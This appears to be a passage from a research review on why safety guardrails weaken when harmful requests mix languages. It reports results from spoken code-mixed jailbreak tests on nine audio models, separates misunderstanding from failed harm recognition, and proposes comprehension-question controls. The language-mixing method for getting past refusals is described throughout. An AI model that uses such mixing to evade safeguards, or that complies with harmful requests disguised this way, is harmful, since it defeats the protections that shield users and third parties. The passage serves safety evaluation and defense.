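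Misunderstanding may matter little in some large models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested closed models from five families in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, using prompts written entirely in one of ten languages. They suspected that models in one family, Grok, might be giving safe replies because they had misunderstood the prompts. An audit found misunderstanding in only 2.2% of Grok's replies, and correcting for it changed the rate of unsafe replies by less than 1%.

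### Harmless requests in the same mixtures

None of those comprehension tests used mixed-language prompts. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) did use them in *SpeechJBB*, although their prompts are spoken. They translated 100 harmful English requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics into German, French, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4o then mixed the languages in all ten possible pairs, with about half the words from each. A speaker of all five languages checked the text and the synthetic speech.

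Nine models that accept audio answered both sets. Averaged over the models and all ten pairs, the results were:

| Requests | Refused | Carried out | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, one language | 81.5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
| Harmful, mixed | 73.6% | 19.4% | 7.0% |
| Harmless, one language | 24.6% | 70.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmless, mixed | 26.3% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The results on harmless requests show that mixing languages made it harder for the models to understand or complete a task. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that if this were the only effect, the models should also have carried out fewer harmful requests. Eight of the nine models carried out more, so the researchers conclude that a failure of safety training is also involved.

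A rough adjustment strengthens their case. If the models misunderstood harmful requests as often as they gave off-target answers to harmless ones, and never carried out a harmful request they hadn't understood, then harmful answers make up 17% of the understood requests in one language (16.4/95.4) and 22% in mixtures (19.4/87.0).

The argument is weaker if a model understands only part of a request. A model that understands the topic but misses the word that makes the request harmful could give a helpful answer on that topic. The judge had instructions to count any on-topic reply that served the harmful goal as harmful, so it could count such an answer even though the model had never recognised the intent. Although complete misunderstanding lowers the harmful rate, partial misunderstanding can therefore raise it.

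The labels are least certain at the boundary between off-target and harmful replies. Two people labelled 180 replies and disagreed on 24, including 21 where they disagreed over that boundary. So the fall in refusals is more reliable than the three-point rise in harmful answers. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of mixing languages, because the single-language average includes English, while six of the ten pairs contain no English.

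SALMoNN was the only model whose rate of harmful answers fell when languages were mixed, from 25% for single-language requests to 14% for mixed ones. The drop is weak evidence of improved safety, because the model carried out only 17% of the harmless mixed requests and refused two-thirds of them. When asked to transcribe ordinary speech in a single language, it produced output that hardly overlapped with what the speaker had said. Voxtral carried out 77% of the harmless mixed requests and 49% of the harmful ones, so its failures are much harder to blame on poor comprehension.

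### How lost meaning lowers a harm score

The same confusion can affect measurements inside a model. Llama-3.1-8B, which many of the refusal experiments used, was one of the small models in the web-reading study. In the four lower-resource languages, it recovered the goal of 15% to 76% of the requests, depending on the language. If a harm direction separates prompts poorly in such a language, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may not have understood the prompts.

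A simple model shows why an average can't distinguish the two. Suppose a model understands a share $q$ of the harmful requests in some mixture. The ones it understands are as easy to tell from harmless prompts as in English, with an AUC of $A$. The ones it doesn't understand score like harmless prompts, so comparing them with real harmless prompts is a coin toss:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = qA + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

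If $q$ is 0.4 and $A$ is 0.99, the AUC is 0.396 + 0.3, or about 0.70. A model that understood every request but recognised harm only weakly could have exactly the same AUC. Splitting the harmful requests by whether the model understood them tells the two apart:

| Invented case | All requests | Understood | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning lost in 60% of requests | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
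| Meaning kept, harm recognised weakly | 0.70 | 0.70 | None |

The average gap between harmful and harmless scores shrinks in the same way, to $q$ times its size in English. A model that understood one request in ten would keep only 10% of the English gap, even if it recognised the harm in every request it understood. Poor understanding could therefore account for some of the weak signal Oppong and colleagues found in African languages, though not for the negative values. They didn't test comprehension separately, and they acknowledge that splitting words into many tokens probably distorts their measurements.

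A high harm score has the opposite weakness, because it may reflect a single alarming English word. This may have happened with the requests that the small models misunderstood but still labelled harmful.

### A control that separates the two

An experiment can distinguish between a model that doesn't understand a harmful mixed-language prompt and one that understands it but doesn't recognize the harm. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one that has the same language mixture, the same grammar and the same parts translated. The model also answers a comprehension question about the mixed text.

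The harmless twin shows whether the model can handle a request in that language mixture. It also gives a baseline for the harm score, as the twins in Minionese would. But the twins differ in their most important phrase, and a model may be able to interpret the harmless version but not the harmful one, so the comprehension question has to test the harmful phrase itself.

Multiple choice works well for this because the model doesn't have to produce anything harmful. For the library question, the options could be:

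- when the library opens tomorrow morning
- when the library opened yesterday morning
- when the library closes tomorrow morning
- where the library is

*Kal* can mean either "tomorrow" or "yesterday" in Hindi, and only the future verb *hogi* settles which. A model that recognises the individual words but not the grammar could easily choose the wrong day. With four options, a quarter of blind guesses are right. If a model answers a share $c$ correctly, the share it understood is roughly:

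$$q = \frac{c - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A model that gets 55% right has probably understood about 40% of the requests. When the model doesn't refuse, its answer to the question and the twins' harm scores indicate where the path broke:

| Comprehension question | Harmful twin scores clearly higher | Likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | Understanding the request |
| Right | No | Recognising the harm |
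| Right | Yes | Turning recognition into refusal |

A wrong answer with a clearly higher harm score would suggest that the model reacted to a word or topic without understanding the request.

Zhou and colleagues already used part of this control when they checked whether Gemini understood their mixed-language requests. Adding harm scores would require an open model.

A correct answer to the comprehension question still leaves some doubt about whether the model understood the request when replying to it, because the model answers the question in a separate run. Being asked what the request means may change how the model processes it. Comparing the harm scores from the two runs would show whether the question changed how the model represented the request.
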